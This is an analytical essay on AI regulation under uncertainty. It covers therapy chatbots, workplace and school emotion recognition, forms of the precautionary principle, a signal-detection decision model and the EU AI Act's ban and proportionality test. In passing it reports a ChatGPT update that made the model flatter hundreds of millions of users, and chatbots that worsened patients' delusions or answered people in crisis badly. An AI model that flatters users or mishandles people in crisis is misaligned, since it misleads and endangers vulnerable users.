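Later reports can overstate a study's findings, as happened with a Danish study of chatbot use. Researchers searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and found 38 whom chatbot use seemed to have harmed, most often by worsening delusions. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they stressed that the study did not document a direct causal relationship and that some patients used chatbots constructively. But *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recorded the study as one event in which chatbot use had "directly led to" worse mental health.

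Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, but that isn't the risk to chatbot users. The true risk could be higher, because most of the 54,000 may never have used a chatbot and staff would not have written down every case. It could also be lower, because some of the 38 may have got worse for other reasons.

### Harms that counting misses

Emotion recognition can harm people even when it makes no error about them. In the hypothetical workplace of 1,000 people, a regulator can count the 95 whom the software wrongly flags as angry. But the employer films everyone, including the 890 whom the software never flags. They all have to think about their faces all day, and they know that a manager could open a record of their moods before a pay review.

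More accurate software doesn't remove this harm to privacy and can increase it. A program that could really read emotions would make fewer false accusations, but it would reveal more of what people had chosen to keep to themselves. An accuracy trial of any size therefore can't resolve the objection.

People's acceptance of emotion-recognition software doesn't show whether it is harmful. An adult who dislikes a therapy chatbot can delete it, but a worker who refuses the camera may fear losing the job, and a pupil has to be in school by law. A 98% acceptance rate at work therefore mostly shows that people want to keep their jobs. The preamble to the EU's AI Act gives the imbalance of power at work and in education as one reason for its ban on emotion recognition there.

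An employer who installs a camera that scores people's faces is certainly watching them, and the dispute is over how much that matters. This kind of harm is therefore not speculative, whereas it is still an open factual question whether a chatbot causes psychosis. A regulator can establish most of the relevant facts about the camera without running a trial, by finding out whom the system records, who sees the results, how long the employer keeps them and whether people can refuse or contest a score without a penalty.

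Some of the harm can be measured too. Daniel Ravid and colleagues pooled 94 samples in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* and found that monitoring slightly raised stress, but found no evidence that it improved performance. Researchers could also test whether pupils ask fewer questions in class when the cameras are on.

If officials can ban a use just by calling it an affront to dignity, they can ban anything without evidence. Supervisors and teachers already watch faces, so regulators should consider what face-reading software adds. Some uses may also be welcome, such as a camera that notices when a driver is drowsy. A regulator who relies on harm to rights should at least name the people affected and what they can no longer do.

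### Recording harm without false precision

When a harm has not been quantified, officials often make one of two mistakes. They leave it out of the calculation, which treats it as zero, or they give it an arbitrary score, such as 7 out of 10 for "dignity", and add that to measured figures.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a better way to judge harms that somebody could in principle count. They begin with a question of a fixed form. For the invented chatbot, it might be how many adults with depression who use the chatbot go to hospital for self-harm each year. The analyst measures the answer directly if possible, otherwise estimates it from partial sources, and failing that asks experts for a range. If the range covers more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst gives no figure and records that the evidence doesn't support even a rough one. The analyst also labels the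 certainty in words, as climate scientists and the writers of clinical guidelines do.

For now, the entry for the invented chatbot should be an abstention, with a note that none of 30 users had a serious event, that the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, and that there are no other data. This is more useful than "no known harms" because the next official can see what data to ask for.

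For harms to rights, a regulator can describe the harm in words and set it beside the benefit in numbers. US agencies do something similar, called break-even analysis, when they ask how large an unmeasured cost would have to be to cancel a rule's benefits. In a workplace of 1,000 people, halving a 1% annual accident rate would prevent five accidents a year, and the regulator would have to decide whether that justifies filming everybody's faces all day. Reasonable people will decide differently, but the comparison makes clear what they disagree about.

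### How much evidence a rule needs

Casper and colleagues argue that a high bar for evidence favours inaction, because the existing evidence is a biased sample. Some harms are harder to study than others, and companies choose what to disclose. Lawyers advise firms against writing down dangers, since the documents could be used against them in court. A regulator that waits for proof may wait indefinitely if the only people able to produce it have reasons not to.

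*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which govern how the developer does it. It argues that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner. Its 15 proposals include registration, independent risk assessments, monitoring reports after release, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. By this reasoning, a state should require the maker of a therapy chatbot to report harms now, but needs better evidence before it bans AI therapy as Illinois has.

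Others want stronger evidence of harm before AI is restricted. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argued that new AI rules should wait until we understand the marginal risks, those beyond the risks of existing computer systems. When Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill on the most powerful models in 2024, he likewise asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Both were discussing AI in general, but the argument applies well to chatbots. Anybody can imagine a harm, and no developer can prove that it will never happen. The women in the Mexican trial felt better, and a ban based on six conceptual articles about psychosis would have denied them that benefit.

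This is a good argument against banning a product with a benefit proven in the field. It is much weaker against banning the hypothetical chatbot, whose benefit is mostly conjecture. It is also a weak argument against a duty to report, since people could keep using the chatbot unless the company couldn't afford to comply. Casper and colleagues call the burden light and note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding parts, but a chatbot company with ten employees might find it heavier.

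Bommasani and colleagues take a middle position. They accept marginal risk as the right question, but also accept evidence other than observed harm, such as simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier industries. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do damage. They recommend a reporting system that starts with a narrow list of harms and combines compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. They admit that compliance can be poor even where reporting is compulsory, as has happened with reports of vaccine reactions.

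Few laws require companies to report harms from AI. Mengesha and colleagues found that the EU requires reports of serious incidents for high-risk AI but doesn't require anyone to publish them. They also found that California's law and New York's, which starts in 2027, cover only catastrophic events at a handful of large developers. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specific to AI. Makers of FDA-regulated medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries, but as of that date the FDA had not approved any chatbot to treat a mental disorder, and a company can avoid this duty too by selling its chatbot as self-help.

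### One standard for harm and benefit

Requiring statistical significance for both benefits and harms makes rare harms much harder to establish. The field trial with 540 people per group could detect the benefit, but detecting that a chatbot doubles the risk of an injury from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 would take about 23,500 people per group. A regulator using this standard could confirm the benefit but would almost never confirm the added risk of injury, even if it meant 1,000 extra injuries a year among a million customers.

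Companies pay for research into benefits, but often nobody pays for research into harms, so a lack of evidence is a weaker reason to doubt harms than to doubt benefits. The precautionary principle addresses how much doubt a regulator may act on. A regulator can reasonably accept weaker proof when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, and weaker proof for a reporting duty than for a ban. It should also consider that untreated depression can cause severe and irreversible harm.

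Evidence of harm should still get the same scrutiny as evidence of benefit. Newspapers pick the worst cases out of millions of conversations, much as journals pick the best trials, and an estimate of a surprising harm from a study of 30 people should be reduced as much as an estimate of a surprising benefit. Diel and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of 1,000 chatbot users showed light to moderate dependence, as measured by a questionnaire that the survey's researchers had developed themselves. A careful official would ask for a better scale, as they would if a company had measured its chatbot's benefits that way.

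## Deciding under the precautionary principle

The state now estimates the invented chatbot's benefit at about 0.17, but the true benefit could easily be zero, and the rate of serious harm could be anything up to about 10%. The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for deciding in that position. It usually holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015), the principle emerged in German law during the 1970s and later spread through environmental treaties. It still has no agreed definition, and versions differ mainly in how much uncertainty should prompt the authorities to act.

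### Weak, strong and absolute forms

Governments adopted the *weak form* of the precautionary principle in 1992 as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments must not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. The declaration does not specify who has to prove what.

Suicide is serious and irreversible, so under the weak form the state couldn't use the lack of proof that chatbots cause suicides as its only reason for not requiring a crisis protocol. But a ban also has to be cost-effective, and the weak form doesn't help determine whether it is. The state could claim to have followed the principle whether it banned the chatbot, ran a trial or allowed sales with conditions.

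The *strong form* comes from the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in Wisconsin in January 1998. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, without requiring the harm to be serious, and it doesn't mention cost. It also puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, so the chatbot's maker would have to show that it is safe, and 30 unharmed users are far too few to do that. The statement doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so one official might accept 3,000 unharmed users while another refused.

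In 2002, Brent Blackwelder, then president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, described an absolute form of the precautionary principle. He wanted authorities to prevent a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. No chatbot could meet this standard, because however many people use it unharmed, the evidence can't rule out a small rate of harm. Human therapists would also fail, since some patients get worse during therapy.

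### When precaution is lawful in the EU

EU institutions rely on the principle in court, so they have had to define it more precisely. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets two preconditions. Officials must have identified a potentially harmful effect, and a scientific evaluation must have failed to determine the risk with enough certainty. Officials must not aim for zero risk, and they should compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Any measure they take should be proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent with earlier measures in similar areas and open to review.

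Precaution in this sense need not mean a ban. The Commission counts funding research or warning the public as precautionary measures, and accepts that doing nothing may sometimes be the right response. It also accepts evidence that can't be quantified, citing a trade dispute over growth hormones in which the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled that a risk assessment does not have to be quantitative. That would help a regulator that has given no estimate of the chatbot's harms.

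According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations normally still have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Authorities can shift the burden of proof to a producer case by case, but not for all products.

The Commission also distinguishes the principle from the caution that scientists build into their estimates, such as a safety margin in an acceptable daily dose. This distinction helps avoid counting the same doubt twice. A state that has already cut its estimate of the chatbot's benefit from 0.60 to 0.34, and then halved it to 0.17, should not also reduce it to zero as a precaution.

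The leading court case concerned antibiotics in animal feed. Farmers used small doses to make animals grow faster, and in December 1998 the EU withdrew permission for four of the drugs because doctors also used them to treat people. Officials feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to humans. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found that one of the four, virginiamycin, posed no immediate risk in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

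The EU's Court of First Instance decided the case, T-13/99, in September 2002. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the court held that the institutions did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real, or to wait until people fell ill. But they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture that nobody had scientifically checked. They first needed as thorough a scientific assessment as possible from excellent, independent and transparent experts. They could depart from the experts' opinion if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific standard.

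The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The institutions had three studies of how resistance might spread, and the court described resistance as virtually irreversible. It let politicians decide how much risk was acceptable and would have intervened only against a manifest error. Segnana approves of leaving that decision to politicians because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks a society should run.

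An EU institution that wanted to ban the invented chatbot on these grounds could point to the 38 Danish patients whom chatbot use seemed to have harmed, and to tests in which chatbots answered people in crisis badly. This evidence is thin and doesn't concern this particular product, but it is more than conjecture. After a proper expert assessment, the ban would probably pass this part of the test. A ban based only on a legislator's conviction that machines can't understand grief would fail it.

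Amodio notes in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* that the EU's highest court treats precaution as a general principle of EU law, but that its use varies widely. Environmental law treats uncertainty as a reason to act, while AI policy tends to treat it as a temporary problem that better data and technical standards will solve. She would prefer AI policy to treat uncertainty more as environmental law does.

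### The objection that a ban is risky too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case against the strong form, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that regulation also creates risks. A ban on therapy chatbots threatens the health of people who would have recovered with one, so the strong form requires the state, as the ban's proponent, to prove that the ban is safe. The state can't prove that, nor can it prove that permission is safe or that an expensive audit won't drive a helpful product off the market. Taken literally, the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing.

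Sunstein explains that people who use the strong form don't feel paralysed because they look at only some of the risks. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics education project, summarises two of the biases he suspects. People tend to trust what is natural over what is new, and they mind losses more than they value equal gains. They then count harm to a chatbot user as a loss, but a patient's lack of a useful chatbot only as a missed gain. Ethics Unwrapped concludes that the principle probably gives little help in judging AI development as a whole, where both the benefits and the dangers could be enormous.

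Sunstein's objection does little to undermine the weak form of the principle, which he accepts. Defenders of stronger forms have tried to say when one risk should take priority over the others.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. He thinks this rule is reasonable only under four conditions, three of which he takes from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes that nobody could accept. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic.

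The chatbot meets the first condition, since nobody knows how often it does harm. It fails the second, because someone with untreated depression has a lot to gain from feeling better. The third doesn't favour a ban either, since a person may die by suicide whether they use the chatbot or go without help. Toys with built-in chatbots, which California has banned until 2031, meet the conditions better. A child without one has other toys, so a ban gives up little.

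In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Daniel Steel argues that precautions must be consistent and efficient. A regulator first decides how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it must be, to justify precautions. A precaution is consistent if the same standard does not also rule it out. If several precautions are consistent, efficiency means choosing the one with the lowest costs and fewest side effects.

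Suppose the state decides that credible reports of deaths are enough to justify restricting a product. Chatbots would meet that standard, because there are credible reports that users have died by suicide. But a ban that left people with no treatment would be inconsistent, because the evidence that untreated depression leads to suicide is far better, and the same standard would rule out the ban. A requirement to have a crisis protocol and report deaths would pass Steel's test, because people could still use the chatbot. A ban might also pass if the state could offer every user a place with a therapist. The result therefore depends on what treatment people would have without the chatbot, as it did in the break-even calculation.

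*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) makes a more recent argument for caution, based on surprises. It compares an option with well-understood consequences to one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis based only on known risks makes the second option look better than it is. The first option is then the better choice if the second's unforeseen losses, weighted by how seriously the decision-maker takes them, exceed its advantage in the foreseen cases. The reasoning is sound, but the premise that most surprises are unpleasant may not hold for therapy chatbots. One surprise in the Mexican trial was that women with the app were more likely to see a psychotherapist.

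### The innovation principle

Some critics want to replace precaution with a rule that favors innovation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, or ITIF (2019), a US think tank, describes an *innovation principle*, which holds that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, so governments should encourage them and add safeguards where necessary. ITIF objects to policies that treat AI as too dangerous to allow at all, before it is proven safe, or without strict rules. Under the writer Adam Thierer's similar idea of "permissionless innovation", people may try new technologies by default, and the state intervenes only if somebody makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm.

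The European Commission has adopted a milder version, in which officials consider how a proposed rule would affect innovation. This is compatible with the weak form of precaution, since both require officials to weigh costs. Thierer's version puts the burden of proof on the state, so the hypothetical chatbot would go on sale.

Some critics see the European version as an attempt by corporate lobbyists to neutralise the precautionary principle, since an industry group promoted it. In Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, a summary of their white paper, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir object that permissionless innovation presents government regulation as the enemy of innovation, and point to the social and democratic harms of lightly regulated AI. ITIF also gives too little support for its premise. Even if most innovations are harmless, this one may not be, and the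 problems that the state "addresses later" may include deaths.

The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution as a matter of degree, where giving priority to one risk means accepting more of another. On this view, the dispute between the two principles is partly about quantities. ITIF's claim is about how often new products are dangerous, while defenders of precaution are usually concerned with how bad it is to miss a dangerous one.

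### One formula for both principles

In 2025 the economist Kim Kaivanto published a model in which the weak forms of both principles follow from the same calculation. It uses signal detection theory, which engineers developed to help radar operators decide whether a blip was an aircraft. For the invented chatbot, it works like this:

1. The state fixes the measure it is considering, here a ban. A different measure would have different costs, so it would need its own calculation.
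2. It chooses a signal of danger. In the company's trial, this could be how many more people got worse in the chatbot group than in the other group. As in the earlier example, a dangerous chatbot doubles the share of people who get worse from 10% to 20%, and a safe one leaves it at 10%.
3. It works out how well the signal separates safe chatbots from dangerous ones. This is the gap between the two average signals divided by the standard error, and is called *d*. With 30 people per group, the gap is 10 percentage points and the standard error about 9, so *d* is about 1.1. With 200 per group, *d* is about 2.8.
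4. It estimates *p*, the share of such chatbots that are dangerous. This is the base rate, and 20% will do as an illustration.
5. It estimates the cost of each mistake. *B* is the extra cost of banning a safe chatbot instead of permitting it, and *M* is the extra cost of permitting a dangerous one instead of banning it.

The state minimises its expected costs if it bans the chatbot whenever the signal, measured in standard errors, is above

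*x* = *d*/2 + (1/*d*) × ln[(1 − *p*)*B* / (*pM*)].

The natural logarithm, ln, is zero when the fraction in square brackets is 1 and negative when it is smaller. So the threshold falls, and bans become more frequent, when dangerous chatbots are common or permitting one would do great harm.

Suppose wrongly permitting a dangerous chatbot is four times as bad as wrongly banning a safe one. The fraction is (0.8 × 1) / (0.2 × 4) = 1, so the threshold is 0.55 standard errors, or about 5 percentage points. In groups of 30 this is 1.5 people, so the state should ban the chatbot if at least two more people got worse in the group that used it than in the group that didn't. This crude rule would ban about 29% of safe chatbots and permit about 29% of dangerous ones.

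Suppose a wrong permission is 100 times as bad as a wrong ban. The threshold drops to about −2.4 standard errors, and the state should permit the chatbot only if at least seven fewer people got worse with it than without it. Only about three people in the group without it are expected to get worse, so this will practically never happen, and the state can ban the chatbot without looking at the trial. If instead a wrong ban is ten times as bad as a wrong permission, the state should ban the chatbot only if at least 11 more people got worse with it than without it, and it may as well permit the chatbot straight away.

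| Cost of a wrong permission, relative to a wrong ban | Safe chatbots banned (30 per group) | Dangerous chatbots banned (30 per group) | Safe chatbots banned (200 per group) | Dangerous chatbots banned (200 per group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 53% |
| Equal | 4% | 24% | 3% | 82% |
| 4 times | 29% | 71% | 8% | 92% |
| 20 times | 82% | 98% | 20% | 98% |
| 100 times | 99% | over 99.9% | 40% | 99% |

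In the top and bottom rows for the small trial, the regulator should act without waiting. Kaivanto lets the regulator set a tolerance for how often the signal could contradict an immediate decision. With a tolerance of 1%, the regulator should ban the use immediately if wrongly permitting it would be more than about 95 times as bad as wrongly banning it. It should permit the use immediately if wrongly banning it would be more than about six times as bad as wrongly permitting it. Kaivanto calls the range between these limits the amber range, where the regulator waits and watches because the evidence could still change the decision.

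A better study greatly widens the amber range. With 200 people per group, a wrong permission would have to be over 130,000 times as bad as a wrong ban to justify a ban regardless of the results. Banning without waiting for results therefore makes sense only when a wrong permission is much worse than a wrong ban and the study would barely separate safe products from dangerous ones. A regulator that can get a decent trial at a reasonable price has much less reason to ban first.

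The formula also shows how a regulator that acts only on statistically significant evidence of harm implicitly weighs the two errors. Its threshold is 1.96, which, with the small trial and a 20% base rate, is the best choice only if a wrong permission is slightly less bad than a wrong ban. Few officials who insist on significance would say they believe that. Kaivanto describes the weak precautionary principle as a correction for this mismatch between scientists' fixed threshold and the consequences that policymakers care about.

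The model answers part of Sunstein's objection, because any harm that the ban does, such as leaving people without treatment, enters the calculation as a cost of banning. But the model has several limits:

- It needs finite costs. Someone who thinks that no benefit can justify a single death from a chatbot has in effect set *M* to infinity, and the formula then always recommends a ban. Kaivanto thinks that strong forms of both principles rest on values of this kind, which is why they can't be reconciled.
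- People disagree about the costs and the base rate, and interest groups have reasons to push them in opposite directions. If the public doesn't trust the science at all, *d* is in effect zero, and even a small difference of opinion about costs puts one group in favour of a ban and another in favour of no rules.
- It assumes that the signal is honest. A company that runs the trial and decides who counts as "worse" can shift the whole scale.
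- It works for a particular use, where officials can list what may go wrong. Kaivanto doubts that it works for general-purpose models, whose possible uses are open-ended.
- It treats the decision as a single choice. Kaivanto shows that a regulator can add the value of learning more later, but has to estimate that value separately.

Another weakness of the worked example is that it counts only people who got worse. A trial of 60 people provides almost no evidence about rare deaths, for which *d* is close to zero. For those, the decision depends almost entirely on the costs and the base rate, which are guesses.

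### Which AI uses call for precaution

The case for precaution is strongest when the possible harm is grave, hard to undo or widespread, because wrongly permitting a use then does much more damage than wrongly banning it. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, 2014) sets the strictest standard, reserving the principle for systemic harm that could end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction, and leaving local harms to ordinary risk management. No therapy chatbot or classroom camera comes close to meeting that standard. The EU's antibiotics ban would probably not have met it either, but there was still a good case for acting early, because resistance spreads between people and countries and can't be recalled.

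The nearest equivalent among AI uses is probably a product that reaches a very large number of people at once. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT when OpenAI released the update that made it flatter them. The company could withdraw the update, but nobody could undo what users had done in the meantime. Slow harms are another candidate. The Commission notes that the principle often matters most where effects appear long after exposure. For example, chatbot toys might change how small children learn to deal with other people, and the children would have grown up by the time researchers could measure the change.

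The rationale for precaution doesn't cover every use. Suppose a haulage company tests a drowsiness detector on 50 drivers for three months, the drivers can refuse, and the company deletes the recordings afterwards. If the detector proves useless, the company can remove it with little loss. Banning such a test would protect almost nobody and would prevent anyone from finding out whether the detector reduces accidents. For cameras that score workers' moods, the main question is whether the intrusion is justified, which is a matter of proportionality rather than precaution because the intrusion is certain.

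The invented chatbot falls between these cases. Its worst harm is grave and permanent for the person affected, but it doesn't spread between users, and the state can limit how many people are exposed. If the chatbot caused one extra serious injury a year for every 1,000 users, selling it to a million people would cause about 1,000 a year. A supervised trial with 1,000 users would cause about one a year, and the trial's staff might prevent it. The OECD also sees a role for expanding use gradually, with regulators using what they learn at each stage to shape the rules. For this chatbot, precaution is a good argument against unrestricted sale and a much weaker one against a trial.

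## Testing a ban for proportionality

When an employer uses a camera to score workers' moods, the intrusion is certain, but a regulator that wants to ban the practice still has to show that a ban is a reasonable response. EU courts check this with the *proportionality test*, which determines whether a measure burdens people more than its purpose warrants. Here the measure is the ban, and it burdens the companies that sell the software and the employers and schools that want to use it. The test has four steps, and a measure has to pass all of them:

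1. A legitimate aim: the measure pursues a purpose that the law recognises, such as protecting health or privacy.
2. Suitability: the measure helps to achieve that purpose.
3. Necessity: no milder measure would achieve it equally well.
4. Fair balance: the burden isn't excessive compared with what the measure achieves.

In technical fields, courts apply these steps lightly. The leading case is *Fedesa* (C-331/88), which the EU's highest court decided in 1990. EU governments had banned certain growth hormones for livestock. Veterinary medicine companies argued that the ban would feed a black market, that better information would calm consumers just as well, and that they would lose a lot of money. The court replied that legislators have wide discretion in such a field, and that it would strike down a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. It added that an important aim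 can justify even substantial losses for some traders.

In *Jippes* (2001), a case about a ban on vaccinating animals against foot-and-mouth disease, the court applied the same approach to uncertain evidence. When legislators can't accurately foresee a rule's effects, the court judges their assessment by the information they had at the time. A good study published five years later therefore doesn't show that a ban was unlawful when it passed.

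Courts apply stricter review to laws that intrude on privacy. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies store records of everybody's calls. A law requiring emotion cameras at work would face that stricter review. But a ban on them mainly restricts the freedom to run a business, which the court gives legislators wide latitude to limit.

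### What the EU ban covers

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits selling or using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission explains how it interprets the article in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's highest court can settle what the article means.

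On the Commission's reading, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, a broad category that includes faces, voices, posture, typing rhythm and heartbeats. Software that records that someone is smiling doesn't infer an emotion, but software that concludes the person is happy does. The workplace includes job interviews, probation and self-employment, and education includes everything from schools to vocational training. The Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

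| Setting | Banned | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | Tracking employees' anger from their voices | Tracking customers' anger, for example to help staff cope |
| Supermarket | Cameras that track whether staff are happy | Cameras that look for customers about to commit a robbery, if they don't track staff |
| Online exam | Detecting a student's anxiety | Following a student's eyes to spot forbidden notes |
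| Language app | An app that reads emotions, if a school requires it | The same app, if a learner uses it privately |
| Office | Scoring a team's mood from video calls | Judging the tone of a written text |

The ban's scope is unclear in places. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* asks whether it covers a program that transcribes meetings and can also infer emotions. The ban mentions only emotions, but the Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes intentions, and the Commission reads the ban as covering both. The lawyer Mateusz Kupiec, in *Teaching without emotions*, would therefore apply the ban to exam software that uses eye movements to flag a student's likely intention to cheat, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's exam example.

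The hypothetical chatbot reads typed messages, so the ban wouldn't apply to it even if an employer gave it to staff. A voice version that inferred sadness from an employee's tone would probably be illegal unless it qualified for an exception.

### How narrow the exceptions are

The Commission limits therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. An employer may use emotion recognition to assist an autistic employee, but not to monitor general wellbeing or stress, or to detect burnout or depression. If software could reliably detect depression early, banning it at work might be a mistake. The best defence of the rule is that few people would want their employer to be the first to know they are depressed.

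The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. An employer might measure the stress of someone handling dangerous chemicals, but couldn't use the data to assess that person's performance. The use must be strictly necessary and limited in time and scale, with safeguards such as a written expert opinion beforehand. The employer also has to run a small proportionality test of its own, by checking whether something less intrusive would work.

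Kupiec doubts that many schools could meet these conditions even with a genuine medical or safety reason. EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate enough for its purpose, and nobody can check a claim that a pupil is frustrated against the pupil's actual feelings.

### Aim, suitability and necessity

The ban easily passes the first step. *Recital 44*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban, refers to discrimination, intrusion and unfavourable treatment of people with little power. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* adds workers' rights to data protection and to health and safety.

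The ban also passes the suitability step, though less clearly. Forbidding the software reduces its use, but an employer can still run a program that infers staff moods from their emails, because text isn't biometric data. A worker might reasonably find that just as intrusive. Data protection law still applies to the emails, and EU courts generally let legislators deal with a problem in stages, so this gap wouldn't invalidate the ban.

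It is harder to show that the ban is necessary, because the same technology is legal in almost every other setting. A shop can use software to read its customers' emotions from their faces, and the Act calls such software a *high-risk* system. The provider must manage risks, keep records, meet accuracy standards and design for human oversight, and the shop must tell people about the software. A company could argue that these duties would protect workers too.

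The main reply is that most of these duties work only if people can act on them, which is much harder for a worker or pupil than for a customer.

| Milder measure | Effect for customers | Effect for workers and pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people about the software | They can go elsewhere | Leaving may cost them a job or a school place |
| Ask for consent | They can refuse without a penalty | They may be afraid to refuse |
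| Set an accuracy standard | Fewer wrong labels | Fewer wrong labels, but the institution learns more about their real feelings |
| Require human review | Somebody can correct a mistake | The reviewer may be the manager or teacher who wanted the software |
| Forbid using the results for pay, grades or dismissal | Few such decisions affect them | It prevents the worst consequences, but outsiders can hardly check what influenced a manager |

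The last row is the best argument for a milder law, and the Commission accepts a version of it. Its guidelines let a call centre use emotion recognition to train employees if the people responsible for HR never see the results and the results can't affect promotion. Trainee actors and teachers may use it in role-play on similar terms. A company could ask why, if keeping the results from HR is enough in training, the law doesn't allow emotion recognition more generally on that condition. One answer is that training is short and has an obvious purpose for the trainee, whereas permanent monitoring would constantly tempt managers to look at the results.

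Existing law had already stopped at least one employer from using AI to analyse emotions. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection law by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The authority ordered the bank to stop and fined it 250 million forints, more than half a million euros. The case supports the claim that a new ban was unnecessary. Without a ban, however, an authority has to find each employer and weigh the interests case by case, after the monitoring has started.

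The EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on inferring emotions, with exceptions for health and research, so the Act is milder than their proposal.

A court applying the *Fedesa* standard would almost certainly find the ban necessary, because it could hardly call the argument from unequal power manifestly wrong. A regulator still deciding whether to pass such a ban should ask the stricter question of whether milder duties would work as well. They probably wouldn't for cameras whose scores reach a manager or teacher, but they might for software whose results only the worker sees.

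### Weak science and intrusion as separate reasons

*Recital 44* first cites "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, listing limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. It then turns to intrusiveness and the imbalance of power. It introduces the intrusion with "therefore", which suggests that emotion recognition is intrusive only because the software does it badly, but accurate software could be intrusive too.

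Kupiec reports that some commentators see a loophole here, because better technology could remove the basis for the ban. He disagrees because he thinks the ban is based mainly on institutions' power over individuals, which accurate software would not reduce.

The scope of the ban supports his argument. If weak science were the main reason for it, the ban should also cover shops, since software misreads customers as easily as it misreads employees. It should be strictest for medical uses, where a mistake can be dangerous, but the Act exempts those. Unequal power explains why the ban applies only at work and in education.

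New evidence can weaken one reason for a ban and strengthen another. If the dispute over whether faces reveal feelings ended with a system that read boredom correctly 95% of the time, the argument that the science is weak would mostly disappear, but the argument that the system is intrusive would be stronger.

Whether evidence of benefit matters to the second reason depends on which right is at stake. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the law may limit privacy if the limit is proportionate, so a large enough benefit could in principle justify an intrusion. But the Charter calls human dignity inviolable, which lawyers usually take to mean that no benefit can outweigh it. García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, describes Article 5 of the Act as a list of practices that nobody can use without risking fundamental rights and EU values. The Act's preamble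 mentions both privacy and dignity.

The exceptions suggest that legislators weighed the intrusion against its benefits. If inferring a worker's emotions always violated dignity in the absolute sense, protecting workers from dangerous machines couldn't justify it. Legislators seem to have decided that saving lives can justify the intrusion but raising productivity or exam results can't. A trial showing that emotion cameras raise test scores should therefore have little effect on the ban, while one showing that they prevent deaths would matter a lot, though employers could probably rely on the safety exception already.

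A legislature that bans an AI use over concerns about both weak science and dignity should state each reason separately and say what evidence would change it. Otherwise, a company with a good accuracy study can claim to have refuted the whole ban, and officials who justified the ban by the weak science can switch to dignity once the science improves.

### Balancing a benefit of unknown size

The last step seems to require a figure for the benefit, which the regulator usually doesn't have. It can often manage with a range:

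1. Name the benefit in terms of what people gain, such as exam results or fewer accidents.
2. Subtract what a less intrusive tool would achieve, because the ban doesn't take that away.
3. Judge whether the largest plausible remainder would justify the intrusion. If it wouldn't, the exact size of the benefit doesn't matter.
4. If it would, judge whether the smallest plausible remainder would too. If the answers differ, the decision depends on evidence that the regulator doesn't have.

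Suppose a school wants software that tells teachers which pupils look confused. No good trial has measured its effect on learning, but a very hopeful guess might be 0.26 standard deviations, the gain that Li and colleagues found for AI tools designed by instructors. If a two-minute quiz in each lesson would achieve 0.10, the software would add at most 0.16 to that. A regulator who thinks that 0.16 doesn't justify analysing every pupil's face all day can ban the software without waiting for a trial. A regulator who thinks it does would need the trial, because the software's true effect may well be zero.

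The judgement that 0.16 isn't enough depends on values, so people can dispute it. But the dispute would be about children's privacy, and another small study wouldn't settle it.

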